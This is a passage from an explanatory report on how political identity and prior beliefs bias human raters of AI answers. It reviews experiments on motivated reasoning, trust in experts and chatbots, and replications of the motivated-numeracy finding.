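It is still unknown how much of the shift on guns or vaccines comes from identity, and the experiment with Spanish and Greek teams can't be used to estimate it. Lifelong Republicans care far more about being Republican than participants cared about Team Spain, which suggests that identity has a larger effect in politics. But lifelong Republicans and Democrats also hold very different prior beliefs, a difference the experiment deliberately removed. Identity could therefore have a larger effect in politics and still account for a smaller share of the total shift.

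### Testing people against Bayes' rule

Another approach is to study people with their real parties and prior beliefs, and check whether they change their minds by the right amount. Tappin and colleagues did this with 501 American survey respondents in one study and 1,004 in another.

Each participant read 16 political statements, eight favouring Democrats and eight favouring Republicans. Half of each group were true, including one that said unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Donald Trump. For each statement, participants gave the probability that it was true, from 0 to 100%. They then saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was right two times in three. The signal has a likelihood ratio of 2, the same as the handgun study in the example above. After all the statements, participants gave each one a new probability.

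Bayes' rule gives a correct answer for every trial. Someone who starts at 60% and sees TRUE should end at 75%, so ending at 80% is five points too far. A politically biased person would regularly move too far after welcome signals, or not far enough after unwelcome ones.

Tappin and colleagues found little of this. In the second study, participants estimated the reliability of the signals themselves, and on average they changed their minds less than their own estimates required, whether the signals were welcome or unwelcome. In both studies, people who did better on a test of analytic thinking came slightly closer to the correct answer. Low scorers seemed to lean against their own party. Tappin and colleagues suggest that this apparent lean was mostly noise, because people tend to start with high probabilities for congenial statements, which leaves careless answers more room to fall than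 to rise.

The result counts against the idea that partisans bend every piece of political evidence. It doesn't rule out motivated reasoning in general, for three reasons. First, Tappin and colleagues deliberately took prior beliefs as given, so their benchmark includes any earlier effect of motives on those beliefs. Second, the word TRUE, with a known error rate, leaves people nothing to reinterpret, whereas Kunda's theory is that motivated reasoning happens when people can construct a justification. Third, none of the statements concerned an entrenched dispute such as gun control, where Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that bias may be more likely.

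Little and Nunnari looked for motivated reasoning in more natural material by changing the order in which people received information. Order does not affect the final belief of someone who follows Bayes' rule. But if learning that their own party supports a proposal makes people want to like it, that news should have more effect when it comes before the arguments, because it can then influence how they read them.

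In the first experiment, participants evaluated real American ballot proposals. An endorsement from their own party influenced their voting intentions more than twice as much as an argument in favour, but it had no more influence when it came first than when it came later. Participants may therefore have inferred that a proposal was good from the endorsement, because they sincerely believed that their party usually supports better policies.

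In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari removed the party endorsements and randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Among participants who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those arguing against. Among participants who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari conclude that political motivated reasoning is less common than researchers usually believe and arises mainly when people are arguing.

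These were opinions about policy rather than judgments of fact, and the null result for party seems to conflict with the Spanish and Greek findings. This may be because participants in the Spanish and Greek studies had no arguments to read. They had to turn a vague impression into "true" or "false", and identity may matter more at that step than in weighing reasons. Nobody has tested this on raters of AI answers, who both weigh reasons and decide whether an answer is true.

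### What each cause implies for correcting ratings

If raters differ because they started with different beliefs, better information should bring their verdicts together. Suppose the two raters in the handgun example read a document that is ten times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. The doubter's probability that the claim is true rises from 0.30 to 0.81 and the believer's from 0.70 to 0.96, so both now mark the answer correct. This works only if they trust the document. Where the evidence is weak or mixed, as it often is on gun laws, honest raters will keep disagreeing however much of it a developer supplies.

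If identity causes the difference, documents may help less, since raters can find fault with an unwelcome one. Hubeny told the Association for Psychological Science that there are few effective ways to counter the motivated part of the bias. Hutmacher and colleagues cite experiments in which payment for accuracy, reminders to be accurate and feedback about bias reduced motivated reasoning to some degree. Payment also reduces cheerleading, in which raters knowingly give a wrong answer that favors their side. Documents wouldn't fix this, because these raters already know the right answer.

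Developers can also change the task by asking raters to assess a source's methods before they see its conclusion, an approach suggested by the blinded judgments in Celniker and Ditto's research. This keeps both prior beliefs and wishes about the conclusion out of the assessment, so developers could use it without knowing which caused the shift. Little and Nunnari's second experiment gives a reason not to make raters commit to a side before they have read the evidence. If raters have to write a justification, as Wang and colleagues' raters did, it is probably safer to ask for it after they have read the evidence than before.

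To test what causes the shift, a developer could have raters from both sides rate the same answers, first without a reference document and then with a strong one. If the gap between the two sides' ratings closed, that would suggest the raters had lacked information. A gap that remained would be harder to interpret, because the raters might be protecting their group or might honestly doubt the document.

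## How raters decide which experts and sources to trust

Few raters can work out for themselves whether a vaccine is safe or how much the planet will warm if carbon dioxide doubles, so they look for an authority that supports or contradicts the answer. Their instructions encourage this. Google, for instance, tells unsure raters in its handbook to look for expert consensus. But raters must still decide who counts as an expert and what most experts think, and their politics can influence both decisions.

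### Who counts as an expert

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) asked 1,500 Americans to imagine that a friend was considering reading a book and wanted to know whether its author was a trustworthy expert. The books were about climate change, nuclear waste and concealed handguns, and their fictional authors all had excellent credentials, including a doctorate from one leading university and a professorship at another. Respondents also read an excerpt in which the author argued either that the danger was serious or that it was small or unproven. The author and credentials were the same in both versions.

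When an author called global warming an established danger, hierarchical individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to consider the author an expert. When the author called the evidence unsettled, egalitarian communitarians were over 50 points less likely than hierarchical individualists to consider the author an expert. The gaps were around 60 points for handguns and 20 to 30 points for nuclear waste.

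The two groups also disagreed about what scientists think. About 78% of egalitarian communitarians said most expert scientists agree that global temperatures are rising, compared with 19% of hierarchical individualists, most of whom thought the experts were divided. Kahan and colleagues compared the groups' answers with reports from the US National Academy of Sciences. Hierarchical individualists tended to misjudge expert opinion on climate, and egalitarian communitarians tended to misjudge it on nuclear waste. Both tended to be wrong about handguns, where the Academy had found the evidence inconclusive.

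Each group of respondents thought the experts were mostly on its side, or at least not against it, so they weren't rejecting expertise. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose 80 of 100 equally qualified scientists accept a claim and 20 reject it. Two raters, one on each side, each count nine in ten of the scientists they agree with as real experts, but only three in ten of the others.

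| | Rater who likes the claim | Rater who dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting scientists who count as experts | 72 | 24 |
| Rejecting scientists who count as experts | 6 | 18 |
| Apparent support among experts | 92% | 57% |

When one rater believes experts agree and another believes they are evenly divided, both can follow an instruction to defer to expert consensus, but the first will mark the answer correct and the second will call the question debatable.

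The survey can't prove that people form their beliefs about the consensus this way, because hierarchical individualists may have read newspapers that quoted more climate sceptics. But the experiment does show that people apply the label "expert" selectively, even when they read the same biography.

### How much credentials count

That experiment can't show whether better qualifications would make up for an unwelcome opinion, because all the authors in it had excellent credentials. *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026) investigated this in three studies of American survey respondents.

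In the first part of one study, 208 people judged how relevant 18 attributes would be in deciding whether someone was an expert. Personal experience, intelligence and moral character ranked near the top, followed by attributes such as a relevant degree. Respondents did not consider an expert's political preferences very relevant, but gave them more weight on topics they saw as politicised.

In the second study, 498 people read short biographies of invented experts on six topics, including nutrition, homelessness and abortion. The biographies gave no hint of the experts' opinions. Güngör and colleagues varied each attribute in the biographies independently to measure how much it added to trust.

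| What the biography mentioned | Increase in trust (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| More years researching the topic | 0.54 |
| A relevant degree | 0.53 |
| Recognition from other scientists | 0.41 |
| Personal experience of the topic | 0.16 |
| A degree from an Ivy League university | 0.11 |
| Recognition from the public, such as many followers | 0.09 |

This is a fairly sensible ranking. People who don't know where an expert stands mostly rely on the things that ought to matter.

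The third study also tested the effect of the expert's opinion. Güngör and colleagues showed 1,776 people, about half of them pro-choice and half pro-life, a biography of a researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. The researcher had either a medical background and a long research record, or a mechanical engineering degree and only a few years of work on the subject. Some biographies also described the researcher as pro-choice or pro-life.

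When respondents didn't know the expert's view, they rated their trust in the medical researcher at 4.92 out of 7 on average and in the engineer at 3.98, so qualifications raised trust by nearly a point. Respondents who learned that they disagreed with the medical researcher gave an average of only 4.01, which removed almost all of that advantage. Those who learned that they agreed with the engineer gave an average of 5.05, about a point more than the medical researcher received from people who disagreed.

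Güngör and colleagues found that a researcher's view affected respondents' trust more than the researcher's qualifications did, with effects of 0.195 and 0.075 on the statistical measure they used. Respondents still trusted the better-qualified researcher more overall, and this advantage did not depend detectably on the researcher's view. The bias toward researchers who shared the respondent's view was about equally strong in the pro-life and pro-choice groups.

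Respondents also thought that a researcher who agreed with them had a more relevant academic background and had studied the topic for longer. Agreement affected these judgments much less than it affected trust, but the effect makes bias harder to catch for developers who rely on written justifications. A rater who dismisses a source because "the author isn't a specialist" may sincerely believe it, but might not have said it about an equally qualified author who reached a different conclusion.

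Abortion is an extreme case, and much of the dispute isn't factual. A medical degree doesn't settle the moral status of a fetus, so respondents could reasonably care more about the researcher's values than they would on a question about vaccine side effects. Güngör and colleagues acknowledge that expertise might matter more than politics on less contested topics. But the climate and handgun gaps in the 2011 experiment were also very large, and the authors whom participants rated in that experiment were making factual claims.

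### When the source is an AI system

People might more easily accept an AI system as a neutral authority because it belongs to no political party. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) found some support for this in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*. They had 1,000 survey respondents rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw labels from GroundNews, which classifies the political leaning of news coverage, and another saw those labels reversed. A third group saw ChatGPT's assessment of whether each headline was credible, and a control group saw no labels.

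Despite the paper's title, the GroundNews labels raised accuracy ratings the most on average. They did so mainly when the headline suited the respondent's politics, and they had less effect on conservatives than on liberals and moderates. ChatGPT's assessments had a more even effect across the political groups. The comparison is a little unfair to institutions, because GroundNews labels show the political lean of the coverage, while ChatGPT assesses whether the headline is accurate, so we would expect people to react more politically to the labels.

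People judge an AI's conclusion less even-handedly when they have a stake in it. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 804 online participants. The researchers described an AI system that had flagged possible prejudice. In one scenario, it flagged a loan manager who was unusually likely to reject mortgage applications from same-sex couples. In another, it flagged a judge who ruled unusually often against companies in pollution cases. Participants were more willing to act on verdicts that fitted their political beliefs, even after the researchers adjusted for their general attitudes to AI.

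The effect on trust was less consistent. It was clear in the second experiment but not the first, and in the third it appeared for scenarios about gay rights but not for those about the environment. Participants were also mostly left-leaning, and they were deciding whether to investigate someone rather than whether an answer was correct, so this is fairly weak evidence about how people rate factual answers.

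DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, came closer to the rater's situation by using factual claims about economics. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one of these views for three rounds with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of it without making anything up.

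Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added true facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Another group read only that AI systems in general can be biased.

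| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Data leans towards the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus facts about Altman | 0.86 |

The stronger message reduced persuasion by 28% and the lighter one by 23%, while the general warning about bias had no clear effect. The share of people who completely abandoned their misconception fell from 34% with no message to 22% with the stronger one. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly. Participants who read the stronger message also wrote and argued more, which suggests they were looking for counterarguments and not just ignoring the chatbot.

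*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 American adults. Participants rated their trust in political headlines, questioned a fact-checking chatbot about them, and then rated them again. One chatbot used left-leaning news outlets and a left-leaning persona, and the other used right-leaning ones. Participants' trust in true headlines rose and their trust in false ones fell, even when the chatbot's political leaning was opposite to their own.

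The chatbot's politics mattered only for true headlines far from the participant's own views; trust in those headlines rose less if the chatbot was also politically distant. This exception is a problem for rating work, because a biased rater is especially likely to mark a true but unwelcome answer wrong. But the overall result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply refuse to listen to the other side's sources. A chatbot that gives a verdict, cites articles and answers questions provides much more information to judge than a one-page biography does.

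### Whether agreement is a fair test of a source

A rater who can't check a claim might defend trusting like-minded sources. If a source is right about the things the rater knows, it is more likely to be right about the rest. Bayes' rule supports some distrust of sources that contradict a well-founded belief, and Liu and Moore accept that effects like the ones they found can come from processing information rationally.

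How much a rater should distrust a source for contradicting them depends on how sure they are entitled to be. If an unfamiliar website that is as likely to be reliable as worthless contradicts a rater who is justifiably 95% sure, the chance that it is reliable drops from 50% to 22%. If the rater is 60% sure, it drops only to 46%. This defence of distrust therefore works well for people who know a lot about the subject, but poorly for those who can't check the claim themselves and most need a rule for choosing sources.

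Agreement is also weaker evidence of reliability when it isn't independent. If a rater and a blogger both got their opinion on gun laws from the same radio host, they will agree whether or not the blogger is reliable. Liu and Moore cite research suggesting that people don't allow for this enough.

Some of the experimental results fit the defence that it can be rational to trust researchers who agree with you. In the abortion study, people who were more confident in their views distinguished more sharply between researchers who agreed with them and those who disagreed, as Bayes' rule would recommend if their confidence were justified. Other results don't fit, because someone might reasonably decide that an engineer who shares their opinion has good judgment, but not that the engineer's degree is therefore more relevant to abortion.

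Another difficulty in the ChatGPT experiment is that a chatbot's supposed bias should sometimes make its argument more credible. If a Republican believes in rent control and a supposedly left-leaning chatbot argues against it, the chatbot is arguing against its own side's usual position. Yet DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warnings linking ChatGPT to the other party still weakened persuasion after they accounted for whether the misconception fitted the person's party. The association with the other party seems to have put people off, rather than a belief that ChatGPT was a poor source on everything, because a general warning not to treat AI as a definitive source had no clear effect.

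So the defence probably justifies part of the effect but not all of it.

### Model names and self-chosen sources

A rater who sees which model wrote an answer has a political cue before reading it. According to *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), the default answers of every model tested except Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, won more approval from liberals than from conservatives on average, although this varied by issue. A conservative therefore has some basis for expecting a liberal slant from most chatbots. But an average slant is weak evidence about whether a particular statement about vaccines is true, and a rater who can check the statement shouldn't need to know which model wrote it.

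In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tested the effect of model names on 1,592 American survey respondents, who read fact-checks by Grok and by Perplexity, a rival AI service. When respondents knew which model had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. Showing raters the models' names could therefore distort a comparison between the two. None of these experiments used paid raters of AI answers, so the size of any distortion in real rating work is unknown.

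Raters who choose their own sources can end up with different answers depending on their party. Renault and colleagues analysed nearly 1.7 million requests for fact-checks on the social network X. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. When the two chatbots checked the same post, they agreed only 53% of the time, and in about 14% of cases one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. If raters chose chatbots in the same way and copied the answers faithfully, a Republican and a Democrat could give opposite verdicts on roughly one in seven such posts.

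Wang and colleagues' raters could not have done this, because their guidelines did not allow them to check facts with chatbots. But they could use a search engine, and someone searching for the effects of concealed-carry laws still has to decide which results to open and which authors to believe. Hiding model names and giving all raters the same list of sources would remove some of these choices.

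Shared sources also carry a risk. He and colleagues found that the chatbots changed people's trust in headlines even when the chatbots' verdicts were wrong. If raters from both parties consult the same mistaken source, they may well agree, and a developer who looks only for political disagreement will miss the error.

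## Whether reasoning ability reduces or amplifies the effect

A developer worried about political slant might hire raters who reason well, but two theories make opposite predictions about whether this would help. According to what Kahan and colleagues call the science comprehension thesis, people disagree about facts because many of them misread evidence or trust their first impression. People who reason better should therefore end up closer to the evidence and to each other. If the theory of identity-protective cognition is right, the political gap should instead be widest among the best reasoners, because they are best at finding support for their group's beliefs.

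Surveys had already hinted that reasoning ability amplifies the effect. In 2012, Kahan's group reported that the Americans who understood science best were also the most divided over climate change. But this was only a correlation, and people who do well on science tests may also follow politics more closely and so know better what their side thinks. A proper test needed a task with a known right answer that skilled people could find and most others could not.

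Kahan and colleagues chose to study numeracy, the ability and disposition to reason with numbers. Motivated numeracy is the hypothesis that numerate people use this skill selectively, and so are more polarised on political data than people who are bad with numbers.

### A table that misleads at first glance

Participants in the experiment saw the results of an invented study of cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns.

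| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to decide whether crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban than in cities without one, or more likely to rise.

Most people use one of two shortcuts on problems like this. Some look only at the top row, where crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, and conclude that the ban made things worse without checking the cities that had no ban. Others look only at the first column and reach the same conclusion because crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and 107 without one. They overlook the difference in group size, since 298 cities had a ban and only 128 did not.

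The right method is to compare the share of cities in each group where crime rose. Crime rose in 223 of 298 cities with a ban (75%) and in 107 of 128 cities without one (84%), so the data favour the ban.

Kahan and colleagues picked the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. They made a second version by swapping the column headings. In that version, crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without one. The data therefore count against the ban, but the shortcuts make it look successful. Two more versions used the same numbers for a skin cream and a rash, a topic that doesn't divide people by party.

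### The gun-control experiment

Kahan and colleagues gave each of 1,111 American survey respondents one of these four versions. The problem was hard enough that 59% of respondents overall chose the wrong answer, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

On the skin-cream versions, participants with higher numeracy did better, and political views made no difference. Only 48% of those in the top half on numeracy found the right answer, but 75% of those in roughly the top tenth did. On the gun-control versions, only 57% of that top tenth were right.

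The main result comes from a statistical model of how liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans would do at two levels of numeracy (three and seven correct answers on the test). At the lower level, partisans were 25 percentage points (±10) more likely to read the table correctly when the data favoured their side than when the data hurt it. At the higher level, the gap was 45 points (±14).

It widened because numeracy helped mainly when the right answer was congenial:

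| | Gain from high numeracy when the data favour the respondent's side | Gain when the data go against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 points (±16) | 3 points (±16) |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 points (±20) | 11 points (±20) |

Kahan and colleagues attribute the pattern to when people stop thinking. At first glance, the table above seems to show that the ban raised crime. A numerate Democrat doesn't want to believe this, so they look harder and calculate the shares. With the column headings swapped, the first glance suggests that the ban worked, and the same person stops there with the wrong answer. A less numerate Democrat might be just as reluctant to believe that the ban raised crime, but can't do the calculation that shows otherwise.

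When the right answer fit their politics, less numerate respondents still did much worse than numerate ones. If respondents had ignored the numbers and ticked their party's position, both groups would have done equally well in those cases.

The claim that numeracy widens the gap depends on the difference between 45 and 25, which is 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the real figure could be 4 points or 36. The margins in the right-hand column are also too wide to rule out a useful benefit of numeracy on unwelcome data, particularly for Democrats. The evidence that a partisan gap exists was much stronger than the evidence that it grows with numeracy, and later studies have mostly shown the same pattern.

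### Attempts to repeat the result

Researchers disagree on how many replications have succeeded. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful replication by an independent team, which used climate change and an Australian sample, against six failures and three mixed results. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, list four successes, including the same Australian study and one by Kahan and Ellen Peters themselves, who repeated the experiment with 1,596 people.

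"Replication" can refer to either of two findings. One is that people read a table better when its result suits their politics, and the other is that numerate people show more of this bias. Only the second is motivated numeracy as defined here. Connor and colleagues reproduced only the first, although their abstract says they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect and, in the same sentence, that they found no evidence of greater polarisation among numerate participants.

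Connor and colleagues tested 746 survey respondents, most of them British. The political table was about whether a stricter border policy made recent immigrants more or less radical. Participants' worldviews affected how well they read it, but the term for motivated numeracy was far from significant on both worldview scales (P = 0.72 and 0.87). The study could have missed a modest effect, though. Connor and colleagues had planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money. Everyone also spent about ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the table, which might have changed how they approached it.

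Stagnaro and colleagues report that Kahan and Peters dismissed failed replications for relying on small convenience samples, arguing that a proper test needs a large, nationally representative sample of Americans. This criticism is fair for some studies. In a guest post on Kahan's blog, Brandt examined a failed replication by Ballarini and Sloman that used 66 students, about 1% of them conservative. That is too few conservatives to test how numerate conservatives read a table.

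The reply is less effective against bigger studies. Persson and colleagues published a preregistered replication in 2021, committing to their analysis before collecting data. Researchers disagree about what it showed. Stagnaro and colleagues list it among the mixed results, while Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, say it found no support for the idea that numerate people are more biased. Three people worked on both the replication and the 2022 paper, so they should know what they meant by the replication, but they are not neutral judges of it.

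In October 2020, Maguire and colleagues ran an experiment on 1,500 American survey respondents, using the original numbers relabelled as data on masks, lockdowns, vaccine side effects and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did equally well on every table, whichever side the data favoured, and numeracy did not change this.

This null result is weak evidence about numeracy, because there was no partisan gap for numeracy to amplify. Numeracy also didn't predict who read the COVID-19 tables correctly, which is odd for a numerical task and suggests that the test had little power to detect subtler effects. The experiment did find a very large effect of ordinary expectations. One table, intended to be politically neutral, compared how often COVID-19 and influenza patients had a dry cough. When the data linked the cough to COVID-19, as most people expected, 84% of participants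 read the table correctly, but only 9% did when the researchers swapped the headings.

Stagnaro and colleagues ran the strongest replication, which they designed to meet the sampling objection. They used a panel that recruits a random sample of American households, and consulted one of the original researchers, who accepted that it was representative enough. They surveyed 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original experiment. Each person saw a table with the original experiment's numbers, presented as data on one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

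Respondents were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their politics. More numerate respondents were also more accurate, and the estimated effect of numeracy was almost the same whether the result was congenial (0.111) or not (0.110). The interaction term, which would capture motivated numeracy, was close to zero (0.002, P = 0.94).

On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was reversed. Respondents in the lower half on numeracy did 19 points better with congenial data (P = 0.001), while those in the upper half did only 2 points better (P = 0.81). This isn't good evidence that numeracy protects people, because only about a fifth of the sample saw that table and the difference between the halves could be chance (P = 0.089). Only taxation leaned towards the original result, and that wasn't significant either (P = 0.069).

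The simplest reading is that the original 20-point difference was largely due to chance, although changes in American politics between 2013 and 2022 or the wording of the new gun-control question could also explain why the results differed. When people interpret tables of data, there is a real partisan gap on many topics, and it is about as large among numerate people as among everyone else.

### How a better judge can have a larger threshold gap

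In the meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues, survey respondents who did better on a reasoning test were also better at telling true headlines from false ones. But congeniality, or how well a headline fit their politics, had a larger effect on their threshold for accepting headlines as true, by 0.16 (95% credible interval 0.09 to 0.24). Congeniality did not clearly change how much reasoning skill helped them tell true headlines from false ones (0.04, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.14).

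A person can be better at telling true headlines from false ones and also more partisan in rating them, because discrimination ability (d′) and response threshold (c) are separate quantities. The table below describes two hypothetical respondents built from the meta-analysis. Their discrimination ability differs by 0.66, centred on the average of 1.19, and their partisan bias differs by 0.16, centred on the average of 0.29. For simplicity, each respondent's thresholds for congenial and uncongenial headlines are the same distance from zero, on opposite sides.

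| | Lower reasoning score | Higher reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination ability d′ | 0.86 | 1.52 |
| Partisan bias (difference in c) | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| True congenial headlines accepted | 70% | 83% |
| True uncongenial headlines accepted | 63% | 72% |
| False congenial headlines accepted | 37% | 28% |
| False uncongenial headlines accepted | 30% | 17% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 67% | 77% |

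The better reasoner is right more often on every kind of headline, including those where the correct answer is politically unwelcome. But politics shifts the better reasoner's acceptance rate by 11 points, compared with about 8 for the weaker reasoner. If raters of AI answers behaved the same way, a developer who selected them with a reasoning test would get fewer errors of every kind but slightly more political disagreement among those selected.

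These numbers also give reason to doubt that people who reason well use their skill to serve their side. Going from an average to a higher score raises d′ by 0.66 from 1.19 and partisan bias by 0.16 from 0.29, an increase of about 55% in each. Carelessness among low scorers would produce the same pattern. If everyone leans equally towards their own side, but some people skim the headlines or click at random part of the time, those people's answers will depend less on both truth and politics, and both numbers will shrink together. The interval for the 0.16 is wide, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, the meta-analysis gives no sign that reasoning skill magnifies the influence of politics more than that of truth.

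Sultan and colleagues recommend caution about the finding because the effect is small. They add that a small effect would explain why small studies missed it, but not why large ones did. They suspect that researchers are measuring different things under similar names, since "ability" has meant numeracy, science literacy, education or intelligence in different studies. The tasks also differ, because a contingency table contains everything needed for the right answer, while judging a headline requires background knowledge. That knowledge may itself be more one-sided in people who think a lot about politics.

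### Differences between topics

An average across topics can hide opposite effects on individual topics. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres asked two samples of Americans (691 and 1,018 people) about 17 scientific issues that other Americans had rated as politically divisive. They combined a reasoning test with measures of open-mindedness and resistance to profound-sounding nonsense, and checked whether people with higher scores held more scientific views.

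Higher scores were associated with the pro-science position in 40 of 68 comparisons (17 issues, two parties and two samples), with neither position in 22, and with the opposite position in 6. On vaccine safety in the larger sample, the correlation was 0.46 for Democrats and 0.48 for Republicans, so higher scorers in both parties were more likely to accept that vaccines are safe.

In the larger sample, however, higher reasoning scores went with more belief in global warming among Democrats (correlation 0.40) and less among Republicans (−0.16). Evolution and the big bang showed the same split. In the smaller sample, no issue had significant correlations in opposite directions for the two parties. The correlations for global warming were 0.30 among Democrats and −0.04 among Republicans.

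Pennycook and colleagues test for identity-protective cognition by asking whether reasoning ability moves Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, and they conclude that the theory gets little support. This standard is demanding, because the gap between able Democrats and able Republicans also grows if ability brings Democrats closer to the scientific view and leaves Republicans where they were. A developer would still see that gap in the ratings. By the looser standard of a wider gap, more able people were more polarised on climate change in both samples. But Pennycook and colleagues are still right that researchers had built a broad theory on a handful of issues, chiefly climate change, that turned out to be unusual.

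People had also held these beliefs for years, and holding a belief is different from judging a piece of evidence. In two follow-up experiments, Pennycook and colleagues asked people to evaluate arguments about climate change in a deliberately partisan way. Higher reasoning scores were associated with, if anything, less polarisation between Democrats and Republicans. If people used reasoning skill to defend their side, higher scores should have been associated with more.

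*Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* comes closer to a rater's task. For this study, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave a paid news quiz to more than 3,600 survey respondents in Austria, Germany and Britain. British respondents, for instance, had to judge the truth of a false claim that, according to the latest census, Muslims make up more than 20% of the country's population. The researchers classified people by their opinions on each issue instead of by party. This matters in Europe because only 53% of the respondents who placed themselves on the left were classified as favourable to immigration.

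Respondents answered 40.5% of questions correctly when the right answer went against their opinion, and did 18 percentage points better when it agreed with them. Each extra point on a 12-item intelligence test raised the share of correct answers by about one percentage point, whether or not the right answer agreed with their opinion. More education also helped on both kinds of question. So ability improved accuracy without closing the gap, much as Stagnaro and colleagues found with tables. The difference in accuracy between the lowest and highest possible test scores, about 13 percentage points, was smaller than the 18-point gap.

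Once Cefala and colleagues separated the topics, the tidy picture fell apart:

| Topic | Change in the congeniality gap per extra point on the intelligence test | Change per extra level of education (five levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Science and public health | +0.7 points | **+4.1 points** |
| Climate and environment | +0.7 points | −0.9 points |
| Immigration | +0.4 points | **−4.5 points** |
| Global inequality | **−1.4 points** | −0.3 points |

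Only the figures in bold are significant at the 5% level. Education made people more partisan about science and less partisan about immigration, and both effects are large. If each additional level of education has the same effect, going from the least to the most educated respondents would widen the partisan gap by about 16 points on science and narrow it by about 18 on immigration.

Cefala and colleagues explain the science result with a simple model. A respondent decides how much effort to put into getting answers right. Being right about something unwelcome is less satisfying than being right about something welcome, and the letter v stands for how much less. With ability θ, the respondent keeps adding effort until the cost of a little more accuracy, C′(q), reaches

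C′(q) = θ(2 − v) / 2

Ability raises accuracy, while strong attachment to an opinion lowers it. If the two are unrelated, the model predicts that more able people will have a smaller gap on average. But if more able people are also more attached to their opinions on a topic, that attachment can cancel the effect of their ability. The researchers found this pattern on science, where people with more ability or education tended to hold stronger opinions. They suggest that attitudes to science are part of how such people see themselves.

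The second half of the study is consistent with this. Respondents retook the quiz after seeing, for each question, a hint that had a 75% chance of being right. They changed only 31% of the answers that the hint contradicted, and were 3.6 points less willing to give up a congenial answer than an uncongenial one. On science questions, people with higher intelligence scores showed more of this reluctance.

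At least part of the science result may reflect the design of the quiz rather than bias. Cefala and colleagues balanced the four science questions so that the mainstream scientific view was right on two and the sceptical view was right on the other two. Educated people who generally trust mainstream science would lose marks on the questions where the sceptical view was right. In daily life, trusting the mainstream view is a good habit because it is right much more than half the time. With so few science questions, one or two unusual ones could also have produced much of the result.

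The quiz was hard, with an average score barely above chance, and its difficulty may matter more than anything discussed above. Cefala and colleagues compare their gap with an estimate of about 2 points from an easier American news quiz, and propose that hard questions leave more room for bias. If they're right, politics will shift ratings most on the answers that are hardest to check, where a developer has the most reason to want capable raters.

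### Checking harder without an identity motive

Even if every replication of the original experiment had found numerate people far more polarised, that would not show that they were protecting an identity. Stagnaro and colleagues point out that numerate people might instead rely more on their prior beliefs, which can be sensible and could produce the same pattern.

A participant who cares only about getting the answer right could still show the full pattern of motivated numeracy. Suppose this participant thinks there is an 80% chance that a study of handgun bans will come out in favour of them, and that their quick reading of a table is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a quick reading that favours the ban is 90% likely to be correct, while one that goes against it is only 37% likely to be correct, so it makes sense to check only the unfavourable reading. In Kahan's tables the quick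 reading was always wrong, so the participant would catch the mistake when the right answer favoured the ban and miss it when it didn't. Only a numerate participant could benefit from checking.

Expectations may have influenced people's answers in the original data. A respondent with average politics and average numeracy was 26 percentage points (±12) more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the ban had raised crime. Kahan and colleagues hadn't predicted this, and suggest that many people of all political views expected a ban to be ineffective. The dry-cough table is a clearer example, because people made the same mistake there with no party position to defend.

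Kahan answers, in a passage that Maguire and colleagues quote, that the correlation between people's prior beliefs and how they read evidence is spurious. A person's wish to agree with their group is a "third variable" that causes both. That may well be true, but it is an extra claim about where beliefs come from, and an experiment in which people read a single table can't test it.

When Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for what respondents already believed about the policy, the advantage of politically congenial results fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 percentage points. Agreement with prior beliefs added a separate 6.1 points (P = 0.014). Measured prior beliefs therefore explained little of the effect of politics. Numeracy didn't enlarge either effect. Surveys measure beliefs imperfectly, so some of the 8.1 points could reflect prior beliefs that the questions missed, but the result is evidence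 against prior knowledge being the full explanation.

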